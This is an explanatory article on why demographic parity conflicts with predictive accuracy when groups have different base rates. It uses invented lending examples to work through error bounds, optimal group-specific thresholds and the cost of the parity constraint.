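# Why demographic parity can conflict with accuracy when groups have different base rates

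## What are demographic parity and base rates?

Demographic parity is a fairness criterion for decisions such as whether to approve a loan. A decision rule meets it when every group receives the favourable result at the same rate. If a bank lends to 40% of the men who apply, it must also lend to 40% of the women. Machine learning researchers use the criterion to check for discrimination in programs that learn from past cases to predict new ones, and sometimes build it into those programs as a constraint. A base rate is the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome is actually positive, such as the share of a bank's female applicants who would repay. Base rates often differ between groups, and when they do, even a perfectly accurate predictor fails demographic parity.

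### Predictions and outcomes

The simplest setting is a yes-or-no prediction. For example, a lender knows some things about an applicant, such as income and past debts, and wants to predict whether the applicant would repay a loan. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the lender's prediction of Y, and G is the applicant's group. Which groups matter is a social and legal question, but race and sex are the usual cases.

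The value 1 is called "positive", but this doesn't mean it is the good outcome. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn that work on loan default commonly treats default as the positive class, because the task is to find risky borrowers. That choice swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives, which causes a lot of confusion. From here on, a positive outcome means repayment, and a positive prediction means a loan.

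Suppose the lender has 1,000 applicants in group A, of whom 600 would repay, and 1,000 in group B, of whom 300 would. The lender approves everyone it predicts will repay. Its predictor is reasonably accurate but makes some mistakes in both groups.

Each applicant then lands in one of four cells. A true positive is someone who gets a loan and would repay it, and a false positive is someone who gets a loan and would default. A false negative is someone whom the lender turns away although they would have repaid. A true negative is someone whom the lender turns away and who would indeed have defaulted. The counts for the imaginary lender are these:

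| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (approved, would repay) | 480 | 210 |
| False positives (approved, would default) | 80 | 70 |
| False negatives (refused, would repay) | 120 | 90 |
| True negatives (refused, would default) | 320 | 630 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

### The rates

Every rate in this subject is one of these counts, or the sum of two, divided by a total. Most confusion about the rates comes from dividing by the wrong total.

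| Rate | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (true positives + false negatives) ÷ all applicants | 60% | 30% |
| Selection rate | (true positives + false positives) ÷ all applicants | 56% | 28% |
| Accuracy | (true positives + true negatives) ÷ all applicants | 80% | 84% |
| True positive rate | true positives ÷ all who would repay | 80% | 70% |
| False positive rate | false positives ÷ all who would default | 20% | 10% |
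| Precision | true positives ÷ all approved | 86% | 75% |

The base rate depends only on the applicants. If the lender replaced its predictor with coin tosses, the base rates would still be 60% and 30%, with a base-rate gap of 30 percentage points. A lender that advertised in other places, however, might draw a pool of applicants with quite different base rates. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020) give an uncontroversial medical example in *Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, a survey of fairness criteria: prostate cancer is among the most common cancers in men and is rare in women, so the base rate for that diagnosis differs by sex.

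The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the loan. The lender approves 560 people in group A and 280 in group B, including some it would have been better off refusing.

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that match the outcome, and the error rate is the share that don't. Group B has the higher accuracy here, even though its creditworthy members are more likely to be refused, because it contains 700 people who would default and the lender recognises 630 of them. The lender could refuse everyone in group B without looking at any applications and still be right 70% of the time. Barocas and colleagues make the same point with a predictor that always forecasts no fatal traffic accident, which is right about almost everybody but provides no information about the risk.

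The true positive rate and the false positive rate avoid this problem because each is calculated from only one kind of applicant. Of the 300 people in group B who would repay, 210 get a loan, so the true positive rate is 70%. Of the 700 who would default, 70 get a loan, so the false positive rate is 10%.

Precision is the share of people approved for a loan who will pay it back. For group B, the numerator is still 210, but the denominator is now the 280 people approved, so precision is 75%. A lender monitoring its loans will look first at precision, while an applicant who knows she would repay has most reason to care about the true positive rate.

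One equation ties several of these rates together:

selection rate = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

The first product is the share of applicants who repay and get loans, and the second is the share who default and get loans. For group B, the selection rate is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28. The selection rate depends directly on the base rate because the base rate determines how much weight each kind of applicant gets.

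### The definition of demographic parity

Demographic parity asks for equal selection rates. In symbols, with P for probability and the bar read as "given",

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

With more than two groups, the same equality must hold for every pair. Other names for the criterion include statistical parity, independence, group fairness and equal acceptance rate. "Independence" is meant in the statistical sense that the prediction is independent of the group.

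Auditors sometimes find it more natural to compare each group's share of the people selected with its share of the whole pool. These shares match for every group exactly when selection rates are equal, as Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) prove in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, a paper from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. Group B makes up half of the lender's applicants but only a third of its borrowers (280 out of 840), so the lender fails this version of the test too.

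Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so practitioners measure how far a rule falls short of it. They either subtract the lowest selection rate from the highest, where 0 means parity, or divide the lowest by the highest, where 1 means parity. The lender has a difference of 0.28 and a ratio of 0.5. To turn either measure into a test, practitioners choose a tolerance, ε, and require a difference of at most ε or a ratio of at least 1 − ε. Barocas and colleagues note that some writers connect a tolerance of 0.2 in the ratio with the "80 percent rule" of American discrimination law. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to a widely used software library for measuring fairness, objects that people use that threshold in many settings where it does not apply.

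The difference and the ratio can give different impressions. In *Group Fairness Metrics*, a chapter of an online course book, Hilde Weerts trains a model on made-up hiring data and gets selection rates of about 23% for men, 15% for women and 11% for non-binary applicants. The difference is 0.12, less than half of the lender's 0.28, which puts the hiring model much closer to parity. But its ratio is 0.48, slightly worse than the lender's. When few people are selected, the difference has to be small, so the ratio is more sensitive. Neither number shows which groups are far apart or what their rates are, so Weerts recommends also looking at the full list of selection rates.

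All of these formulas use only the prediction and the group, not the outcome Y. Fairlearn's function for the parity difference takes the true outcomes as an input but doesn't use them, so shuffling the record of who repaid would not change the result.

An invented mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues shows that two rules can both satisfy demographic parity yet differ widely in accuracy. A bank screens 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time, and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 would. Two of the screening rules they consider each pass exactly 30% of both groups, so both satisfy demographic parity. The first rejects 70% of the people who would repay and passes 30% of those who would not, in both groups, which is no better than choosing applicants at random. The second rejects only 30% of those who would repay. Their counts imply that the first rule classifies about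 59% of applicants correctly and the second about 81%.

### Why the measure appeals

Much of demographic parity's appeal also comes from leaving out the outcome, which is often hard to observe. A lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The tables above are complete only because the example is invented. A real lender could fill in the top two rows after some years, but would have to guess at the rest. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing predictive systems from the outside, calls access to the true outcomes "a strong assumption".

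The difficulty is greater in hiring, because the data usually record whom a manager chose, and that choice may itself be prejudiced. Makhlouf and colleagues point out that it matters how the designer defines the outcome. A college that predicts who will be admitted has only past decisions by admissions staff in its records, while one that predicts who will graduate with high marks can check its predictions once the students graduate. An auditor can measure demographic parity without outcome data, starting on the day the system makes its first decisions.

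The audit requires only counting and division, using a list of decisions and a list of group memberships. Under New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and information about the audit is public. Rules adopted by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) require the auditor to calculate a selection rate for each category of sex and of race or ethnicity. Dutch authorities use the same arithmetic in cases where being selected is unwelcome. Bargh and colleagues describe an investigation of checks on students' eligibility for government grants, and a framework in which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights calls for this kind of comparison whenever an organisation uses profiling to choose people for closer scrutiny.

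Even this simple audit requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and many organisations do not collect that information or have it for only some people. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) examines this problem through experiments that hide group labels from the methods meant to reduce unfairness. Some runs hide a fifth of the labels and others hide all of them, to test whether the audit results would support a different choice of method.

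Demographic parity also deals with proxies, which are information that can stand in for group membership. Deleting sex from the data tends not to stop a program from discriminating by sex, because the program can infer it from other data. Barocas and colleagues give the example of browsing history. A visit to pinterest.com was at one time slightly more likely to come from a woman. That one visit is weak evidence of a particular person's sex, but a few hundred such signals together can identify it quite reliably. A program that would have used sex can therefore reconstruct it from the other columns and make practically the same decisions.

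*Building classifiers with independency constraints* (Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, 2009) is one of the early machine-learning papers on this sort of problem. It starts from data that contain undesirable dependencies, which a program trained on them will carry over into its predictions. It proposes and tests two methods for finding an accurate model whose predictions are nonetheless independent of a given two-valued attribute.

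Requiring equal selection rates prevents a program from using proxies to select one group at a higher rate, because the test depends only on the program's decisions, whether they were based on group membership itself, a postcode or a thousand websites. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) points out that under demographic parity, learning what decision a person received gives no clue to that person's group. With the imaginary lender, the chance that an applicant belongs to group B is 50% before the decision is known. An approval lowers it to 33%, and a refusal raises it to 62%. With equal selection rates, it would stay at 50% either way. This protection covers only the groups being compared, and *Fairness Through Awareness* shows that a rule can satisfy parity for a group as a whole while treating some part of that group very differently.

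Some writers defend demographic parity on moral grounds, arguing that each group has an equal claim to the good being distributed. Barocas and colleagues suspect that it is popular among researchers because it is often the easiest criterion to handle mathematically. Its simplicity also means that it does not separate useful predictors from proxies for group membership. Suppose that income helps to predict repayment and that incomes are higher in group A. A lender that relies on income may then approve a larger share of group A and violate demographic parity, just as it would if it relied on a postcode that only revealed the applicant's group.

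## Why can a perfect predictor not satisfy demographic parity when base rates differ?

As Weerts explains in *Group Fairness Metrics*, a perfect predictor can fail demographic parity because the definition leaves out the outcome. The argument has four steps:

1. A perfect predictor outputs 1 for everyone whose outcome is 1 and for nobody else.
2. In each group, the people it selects are therefore exactly the people with a positive outcome, so the group's selection rate equals its base rate.
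3. If two groups have different base rates, their selection rates differ by the same amount, and the predictor violates demographic parity.
4. Making the selection rates equal means changing some predictions. All of them were correct, so each change creates an error.

The equation that relates the rates gives the same result, because a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 make the selection rate equal to the base rate. The argument doesn't depend on how the predictor works or why the base rates differ. If the base rates are equal, a perfect predictor satisfies demographic parity.

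### Is a perfect predictor discriminatory?

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) give the best-known statement of the argument in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and they credit Dwork and colleagues with arguing earlier that demographic parity is seriously flawed. They raise two objections. First, a lender could satisfy the criterion by choosing qualified applicants in one group and unqualified applicants in the other, as long as the percentages match. They think this could happen without ill will, when the lender has little data about the second group and is more or less guessing. Second, demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor whenever the outcome is correlated with the group, which they say is common. They conclude that the resulting loss can be substantial.

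They also make a moral claim, that the perfect predictor "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". The four steps don't depend on this claim, so someone could accept all of them and still conclude that accuracy is the wrong goal.

*Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy* (2026) comes close to that view. One advantage it gives for demographic parity is that the criterion "blocks transfer of historical base rates" to new decisions. The paper treats the base-rate gap in a dataset as a measure of historical inequity. It objects that under criteria based on recorded outcomes, a model that perfectly reproduced a biased history would count as fair. Terminology was already unsettled in the early literature. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) calls the base-rate gap in the data "discrimination",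 so by its definition a perfect predictor has exactly as much discrimination as the data.

People disagree about when a difference in outcomes justifies a difference in decisions. Few people would object to a perfect test for prostate cancer because it gave more positive results for men. Loan repayment is a harder case. Suppose that group B repays less often because employers have long paid its members less. A perfect predictor would be right about each applicant, but its decisions would still carry the effects of low wages into the credit market. Anyone who says this predictor does not discriminate has to believe that a person's outcome is a legitimate reason for a decision, however that outcome came about. That may be true of some decisions and false of others, but calculations with base rates can't show whether it is.

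### The lender with a perfect predictor

Suppose the lender replaces its predictor with a perfect one. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, it approves exactly the 600 in group A and the 300 in group B who would repay, so the selection rates are 60% and 30%.

A regulator then requires equal selection rates, and the lender picks a common rate s between 30% and 60%. In group A, it has to refuse 600 − 1,000s people who would repay. In group B, it has to approve 1,000s − 300 people who would default. Adding the two numbers cancels s, so any common rate in this range produces 300 errors among 2,000 applicants and lowers accuracy from 100% to 85%.

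| Common selection rate | 30% | 45% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A: refused, would repay | 300 | 150 | 0 |
| Group A: true positive rate | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Group A: false positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Group A: precision | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Group B: approved, would default | 0 | 150 | 300 |
| Group B: true positive rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Group B: false positive rate | 0% | 21.4% | 42.9% |
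| Group B: precision | 100% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Total errors | 300 | 300 | 300 |

At 45%, the lender makes 450 loans in each group. All 450 borrowers in group A repay, but another 150 applicants who would have repaid are denied loans. In group B, all 300 creditworthy applicants get loans, and so do 150 of the 700 who would default.

The lender also has to decide which 150 people in each group to misclassify, and the perfect predictor can't guide that choice because it gives the same answer for everyone who would repay. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) derives the most accurate rule for this situation, which amounts to a lottery. At a common approval rate of 45%, the lender would refuse each creditworthy applicant in group A with probability 25% and approve each future defaulter in group B with probability 21.4%.

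Common selection rates outside the range produce more errors. At 20%, the lender refuses 400 creditworthy people in group A and 100 in group B, for a total of 500 errors. At 70%, it approves 100 defaulters in group A and 400 in group B, which is also 500 errors. Each percentage point further outside the range moves the selection rate away from both groups' base rates and adds 20 errors.

### Errors in opposite directions

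When people say that demographic parity "biases" a perfect predictor, they may mean it in the statistical sense that the new errors are systematic. The lender's only errors are refusing applicants in group A who would have repaid and lending to applicants in group B who will default. With a common approval rate of 45%, the lender's approval rate is 15 percentage points too low in group A and 15 points too high in group B.

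Before the change, applicants with the same outcome got the same decision regardless of group. After it, an applicant who would repay has a 75% chance of a loan in group A and a 100% chance in group B. An applicant who would default has no chance in group A and a 21.4% chance in group B. Group B may not benefit from all of its extra loans, because a person who defaults may lose their collateral and find it harder to borrow later.

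Kamiran and Calders prove that this pattern is general. They consider every rule that is as accurate as possible for its gap in selection rates, defined as group A's rate minus group B's. If such a rule approved someone in group A who would default, refusing that person would remove an error and reduce the gap, so the rule couldn't have been optimal. The same reasoning excludes a rule that refuses someone in group B who would repay. The only errors left are refusals of creditworthy people in group A, which has the higher base rate, and approvals of defaulters in group B.

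To make these changes, the lender has to know each applicant's group when it decides and treat the two groups differently. Kamiran and Calders would rather a program use group membership only while it learns, partly because using it to make decisions may amount to "reverse discrimination", for which the user could be legally accountable. They therefore treat their optimal rules as a theoretical upper limit that practical methods should approach.

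### A bound for every predictor

The lending example starts with a perfect predictor and damages it as little as possible. One might hope that some other predictor, built with demographic parity in mind from the start, could do better. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that none can. For any predictor that satisfies demographic parity,

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ base-rate gap

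The proof needs only two facts. The first concerns a single group. False positives push the selection rate above the base rate and false negatives push it below, so if both are counted as shares of the whole group,

selection rate − base rate = false positives − false negatives

The error rate is the sum of the same two shares. The difference between two numbers that are not negative can't be larger than their sum, and therefore

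|selection rate − base rate| ≤ error rate

where the vertical bars mean the size of the difference, ignoring its sign. A group's selection rate can thus never be further from its base rate than the group's error rate.

The other fact is the triangle inequality, which for points on a line means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Write b for a group's base rate, e for its error rate and s for the selection rate that both groups share under demographic parity. Going from one base rate to the other by way of s gives

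|b_A − b_B| ≤ |b_A − s| + |s − b_B| ≤ e_A + e_B

which is the bound.

At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the gap or more. The imaginary lender's two error rates add up to at least 30%, so they can't both be below 15%. Zhao and Gordon point out that this minimum could be large in settings such as criminal justice, where they expect large base-rate gaps.

The bound is tight, meaning that some predictors reach it exactly. Zhao and Gordon show this with an extreme case where everyone in one group has a positive outcome and nobody in the other does, so the gap is 1. A predictor that selects everybody satisfies demographic parity, and its error rates of 0 in the first group and 1 in the second sum to 1. The lending example reaches the bound with a smaller gap. At every common rate from 30% to 60%, the two error rates sum to 30%, and at 45% each is 15%.

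More data or a better algorithm cannot overcome the bound, because the proof uses only rates. Zhao and Gordon were mainly interested in fair representations, which are versions of the data re-encoded so that nobody can tell from them which group a person belongs to. Any predictor that uses only such a representation satisfies demographic parity, so the bound applies to it. The journal version, *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2022), compares the theorem to an uncertainty principle. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), which studies the limits of finite checklists of fairness criteria, includes the theorem among earlier impossibility results. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019), in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, add that the perfect predictor would satisfy a requirement of equal error rates, and would also satisfy equalized odds, which Hardt and colleagues had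 proposed as an alternative to demographic parity.

An ordinary predictor's error rates may sum to much more than the bound. In the invented mortgage example from Bargh and colleagues, the base rates are 33.3% for experienced workers and 10% for young workers, so the error rates must sum to at least 23.3%. The more accurate of the two screening rules has error rates of about 16.7% and 26%, which sum to 42.7%. A perfect predictor adjusted to the same selection rate of 30% would have error rates of 3.3% and 20%, which sum to exactly that minimum. The rest of the screening rule's errors come from its imperfect information, but how such errors combine with those caused by demographic parity is more complicated.

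### Allowing a tolerance

If the selection rates may differ by up to a tolerance d, the route from one base rate to the other has an extra stretch in the middle, from one group's selection rate to the other's, which is at most d long. The bound becomes

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ base-rate gap − d

With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, the lender could approve 50% of group A and 40% of group B. It would refuse 100 people who would repay and approve 100 who would default, so the error rates would sum to 20%. With a tolerance of 30 points, it could use the perfect predictor.

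Tolerating a difference in selection rates makes a low error rate possible but does not guarantee one, as Zhao and Gordon note. The lender's original, imperfect predictor had selection rates of 56% and 28%. With that 28-point difference, the lower bound on error is only 2%, but the predictor's error rates were 20% and 16%.

When the tolerance is a ratio, accuracy depends on which selection rates the lender chooses. Suppose group B's rate must be at least 0.8 times group A's. Starting from the perfect predictor, the lender could leave group A at 60% and raise group B to 48%, which causes 180 errors. It could also leave group B at 30% and lower group A to 37.5%, which causes 225. The higher rates cause fewer errors because the ratio allows a larger gap between the groups when group A's rate is higher.

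### When one group is smaller

Zhao and Gordon's bound gives both groups' error rates equal weight, even if one group is far larger. Overall accuracy, in contrast, weights each group by its share of the population. If these shares are w_A and w_B, a perfect predictor moved to the common selection rate s has an overall error rate of

w_A × (b_A − s) + w_B × (s − b_B)

With groups of equal size, s cancels out, as it did for the lender. Otherwise it is cheapest to leave the larger group alone and move the smaller group all the way. The minimum is then

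overall error rate = smaller group's share × base-rate gap

Kamiran and Calders prove this formula. They also prove that each percentage point removed from the gap lowers accuracy by the same amount.

Suppose group B makes up a tenth of the lender's 2,000 applicants. Group A now has 1,800 people, of whom 1,080 would repay, and group B has 200, of whom 60 would. The lender keeps group A's selection rate at 60% and raises group B's to match by approving 60 people who will default, so its error rate across all applicants is 3%.

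Overall accuracy is 97%, but all 60 errors are in group B, where the error rate is 30% and half of the borrowers default. Zhao and Gordon warn that the overall error rate can be low while the minority's is high.

The errors also occur in the smaller group if it has the higher base rate. With 200 applicants in group A and 1,800 in group B, the most accurate approval rate for both groups is 30%. The lender then refuses 60 of the 120 people in group A who would repay, and the overall error rate is again 3%. The most accurate rule under demographic parity therefore approves both groups at the majority's base rate. This gives the minority too few loans if its own base rate is higher and too many if it is lower.

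The lender may also have a fixed sum to lend. Kamiran and Calders show that if the total number of positive decisions is fixed, the minimum overall error rate becomes 2 × w_A × w_B × gap. When group B makes up a tenth of the applicants, this is 5.4%. The lender still makes 1,140 loans, now at a common rate of 57%. It refuses 54 people in group A who would repay and lends instead to 54 people in group B who will default. When the groups are of equal size, fixing the total does not raise the minimum error rate, because both formulas give half the gap.

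Xian and colleagues extend the calculation to any number of groups and to more than two possible outcomes. For a yes-no outcome, the best common selection rate is the median of the groups' base rates, weighted by population. Suppose three groups of equal size have base rates of 60%, 50% and 30%. The best common rate is 50%, which gives error rates of 10%, 0% and 20% respectively. The overall error rate is 10%.

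### Numerical outcomes

When a model predicts a number, such as the monthly payment a borrower could afford, demographic parity requires the whole distribution of predictions, not just the average, to be the same in both groups. *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* (Zhao, 2021) shows that a similar bound holds, with the base-rate gap replaced by the Wasserstein distance between the groups' outcome distributions.

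The Wasserstein distance is also called the earth mover's distance. If each group's outcomes are pictured as a heap of earth spread along a line, with both heaps the same size, it is the smallest average distance the earth has to move to turn one heap into the other. When outcomes can only be 0 or 1, it equals the base-rate gap, because that is the share of the earth that has to move from 0 to 1.

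This distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the proof can follow the same steps. The distance between a group's outcomes and its predictions can't exceed the average size of its errors, because replacing each person's outcome with their prediction is one way to turn the first distribution into the second. Since both groups have the same distribution of predictions, their average error sizes must sum to at least the distance between their outcome distributions.

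This sum is also at least as large as the difference between the groups' average outcomes. If the members of group A can afford $500 a month on average and those of group B $300, the average errors must sum to at least $200, so the predictions for at least one group must be off by $100 or more on average. Zhao also shows that the two groups' mean squared errors sum to at least half the square of the difference between the average outcomes.

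Demographic parity can reduce accuracy even when two groups have the same average. Suppose everyone in group A can afford exactly $300, while half of group B can afford $200 and the other half $400. The averages are the same, but the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions is $100.

Zhao also gives an example in which a predictor reaches the bound. The outcomes in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, centred on −1 in one group and on 1 in the other, and the predictor's features have the same distribution in both. A predictor that ignores the group and predicts halfway between the two groups' outcomes is too high by 1 for everyone in the first group and too low by 1 for everyone in the second. These errors sum to 2, which is the distance between the two curves.

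### What the argument assumes

All of these calculations treat the recorded outcomes as correct, and base rates can differ even when the records are correct. Kamiran and Calders give the example of borrowers whose families would help with the mortgage if the borrowers lost their jobs. A bank can't easily observe this support. If it is more common in one ethnic group than in another, the groups will have different repayment rates, and the records will show that difference accurately. Kamiran and Calders consider accuracy "clearly the right thing" to optimise here.

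They concede that insisting on high accuracy is debatable when the records come from a biased process. They still judge methods by accuracy because the alternative is to guess whose records are wrong, and an evaluation based on such a guess would favour methods that relied on the same guess. But if the records are wrong, a predictor that matches them perfectly repeats their mistakes, and some of the 150 "errors" in group B may be corrections.

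The calculations also aim to preserve accuracy, which counts every error equally, so they give the lender no reason to prefer any common rate between 30% and 60%. In practice it would have a strong preference, because some errors cost more than others. Suppose that each default costs it $5,000 and each refusal of a good borrower costs it $1,000 in lost profit. Compared with the perfect predictor, a common rate of 60% costs $1.5 million, 45% costs $900,000 and 30% costs $300,000. A public lender that aims to reach every creditworthy borrower might well choose 60%, but a commercial one would choose 30%. At that rate, nobody in group B would gain a loan, and 300 people in group A who would have repaid would lose theirs.

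## What is the most accurate decision rule under demographic parity?

A real lender has, at best, an imperfect model that gives each applicant a score, an estimated probability that the applicant would repay. The lender approves everyone whose score is above a chosen threshold. To satisfy demographic parity with as few errors as possible, it generally has to use a different threshold for each group.

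Assume for now that the scores are calibrated within groups A and B. In each group, 90% of the people who score 0.9 would repay, and the share who would repay matches the score at every other score too.

### The 50% rule

Approving someone with a score of s is a mistake with probability 1 − s, and refusing them is a mistake with probability s, so approval is less likely to be a mistake when s is above one half. The rule that approves exactly these people is called the Bayes-optimal classifier, and no other rule using the same information makes fewer errors on average.

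The 50% threshold assumes that all errors count equally. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, also allow the two kinds of error to be weighted differently, which moves the threshold. If a default costs the lender five times as much as turning away a good borrower, the lender should approve only people who score above 83%. The rest of this section counts errors equally.

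Suppose the lender's model sorts applicants into four bands:

| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 525 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 275 | 650 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The base rates are still 60% and 30%. In group B, for example, the bands contain 135, 60, 40 and 65 people who would repay, or 300 in total.

The 50% rule approves the top two bands, which contain 625 people in group A and 250 in group B. It is wrong for one in ten applicants in the outer bands and four in ten in the middle bands, for a total of 320 expected errors among 2,000 applicants, or an error rate of 16%.

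### Which decisions to change

The selection rates are 62.5% for group A and 25% for group B. To make them equal, the lender has to reverse 375 decisions, by refusing people in group A it would have approved or approving people in group B it would have refused.

Some reversals add far fewer expected errors than others. Refusing a group A applicant who scores 0.6 raises the chance of a mistake from 0.4 to 0.6, which adds 0.2 expected errors. Refusing one who scores 0.9 raises it from 0.1 to 0.9, which adds 0.8. In group B, approving someone who scores 0.4 adds 0.2, and approving someone who scores 0.1 adds 0.8. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) explains that the lender should begin by reversing its decisions on the lowest-scoring people it approved in group A and the highest-scoring people it refused in group B.

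| | Decisions reversed | Extra errors for each | Remaining gap in selection rates | Total expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% rule | 0 | – | 37.5 points | 320 (16%) |
| After the borderline cases | 200 | 0.2 | 17.5 points | 360 (18%) |
| After the clear cases | 175 more | 0.8 | 0 | 500 (25%) |

Changing the decisions on borderline cases closes more than half of the gap and adds only 40 errors. After that, the lender has to refuse people in group A who will very probably repay, or approve people in group B who will very probably default. Closing the remaining 17.5 points this way adds 140 errors.

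The lender can take the 175 clear cases from either group, so any common selection rate from 35% to 52.5% gives the same total. At 45%, the lender refuses 75 of the 525 people in group A who score 0.9 and approves 100 of the 650 in group B who score 0.1. It has to choose both the 75 and the 100 by lottery, as with the perfect predictor.

Under the 50% rule, an applicant who would repay has an 89% chance of a loan in group A and a 65% chance in group B. At a common selection rate of 45%, those chances are 68% and 82%. Demographic parity therefore reverses the difference in true positive rates here, and it also created a difference when the lender had a perfect predictor.

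### The formula for the thresholds

For any selection rate within a group, the most accurate choice is to take the people with the highest scores. The best rule under demographic parity therefore always consists of one threshold for each group, and only the positions of the thresholds remain to be found. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, give them as

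threshold for A = 1/2 + t / (2w_A)

threshold for B = 1/2 − t / (2w_B)

where w_A and w_B are the groups' shares of all applicants, and group A is the one with the higher selection rate under the 50% rule. The number t is 0 if that rule already satisfies parity. Otherwise it is just large enough to make the selection rates equal.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful test with a given rate of false alarms. A more direct argument compares the errors added by closing the gap in each group. Refusing someone in group A with a score of s adds 2s − 1 expected errors, and approving someone in group B adds 1 − 2s. Reversing one decision changes a small group's selection rate more than a large group's, so the number of reversals needed to close the gap by a given amount is proportional to the group's size. The expected errors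 added per unit of gap closed are therefore w_A(2s − 1) in group A and w_B(1 − 2s) in group B. If this quantity were lower in one group, the lender could reduce errors by making more of its changes there. At the best thresholds the two quantities are equal, and setting both to t and solving for s gives the formula.

So t is the increase in the overall error rate for each unit by which the gap shrinks. In the four-band example, each group's share is one half and the last reversals add 0.8 errors each, so t is 0.4 and the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.1. Closing the last 17.5 points of the gap therefore lowers accuracy by 0.4 × 17.5 = 7 points, as in the table.

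The lender needs a lottery because both thresholds fall exactly on a band. Zeng and colleagues' full formula includes a probability of approval for people whose score equals the threshold. If scores vary continuously, almost nobody has a score exactly at the threshold, so the lottery is unnecessary.

Because t is divided by the group's share, the smaller group's threshold moves further. Suppose group A has 1,800 applicants and group B has 200, with the same proportions in each band as before. Reversing one decision in group B closes half a percentage point of the gap, while reversing one in group A closes about a twentieth of a point. The lender can reach parity by approving 75 more people in group B, 20 who score 0.4 and 55 who score 0.1. Here t is 0.08, so group B's threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Group A's rises only to 0.54, which changes no decisions because nobody scores between 0.5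 and 0.54.

These changes add 48 errors, all in group B, where the error rate rises from 16% to 40%. The overall error rate rises from 16% to 18.4%.

To apply the formula to real data, Zeng and colleagues first train an ordinary model, without any fairness constraint, to estimate the scores. The gap in selection rates never grows as t rises from 0 towards its final value, so they can then find t by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. If the law or the lender's policy permits some difference in selection rates, the search stops at a smaller t. If the permitted difference later changes, they must repeat the search but don't have to retrain the model.

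Allowing a small gap can preserve a lot of accuracy, because the last reversals needed to reach parity each add the most expected error. In the four-band example, allowing a gap of 10 points reduces the errors from 500 to 420. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, prove more generally that as the permitted difference shrinks, each further step towards parity reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before. With a perfect predictor, every reversal adds one error, so the trade-off is the straight line that Kamiran and Calders found.

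### The cost of parity

The rule that satisfies parity makes 500 errors, compared with 320 for the lender's best unconstrained rule. Menon and Williamson define the cost of a fairness constraint as this difference, which here is 180 errors, or 9 percentage points.

With a perfect predictor and the same base rates, demographic parity reduced accuracy by 15 points. The reduction is smaller for the less accurate model because many of its predicted probabilities are close to 50%, and changing those decisions adds few expected errors. The less accurate model still has a higher total error under parity, at 25% rather than 15%.

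The two groups' error rates sum to 32% under the 50% rule, which violates parity, and to 50% under the best rule that satisfies it. The lower bound of 30% on this sum therefore does not measure the accuracy lost by requiring parity.

Demographic parity can involve no loss of accuracy even when base rates differ. Suppose the base rates are 10% and 30%, and the lender knows nothing useful about any applicant except their group. Everyone in the first group then scores 0.1 and everyone in the second scores 0.3. The most accurate rule approves nobody, so both selection rates are zero and the rule satisfies demographic parity. Requiring parity therefore doesn't reduce accuracy here, although rejecting every applicant is hardly a success for fairness.

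Parity can also reduce accuracy when base rates are equal. Suppose both groups have a base rate of 40%, but the lender has good data only about group A. In that group, 375 people score 0.9 and 625 score 0.1, while all 1,000 people in group B score 0.4. The 50% rule approves 37.5% of group A and nobody in group B. The most accurate way to reach parity is to approve 375 people in group B, which adds 75 errors. An imperfect predictor can therefore violate parity just because the data are better for one group.

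Menon and Williamson relate the accuracy lost under parity to how closely the information that predicts the outcome also predicts the group. In one of their examples, people are spread evenly along a line from −1 to 1, and everyone above 0 has a positive outcome. Everyone above a second cutoff belongs to the protected group. If that cutoff is also 0, the group and the outcome coincide, and full parity raises the minimum error rate from zero to 50%. If the cutoff is 0.5, the minimum under full parity is about 17%. It is lower partly because the protected group is smaller and partly because the selection rates would be closer even without the parity requirement.

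### When the rule may not use group membership

The law often restricts decisions based on group membership, so many methods use group membership only in training, as Kamiran and Calders preferred. The finished rule uses an applicant's other features but not their group.

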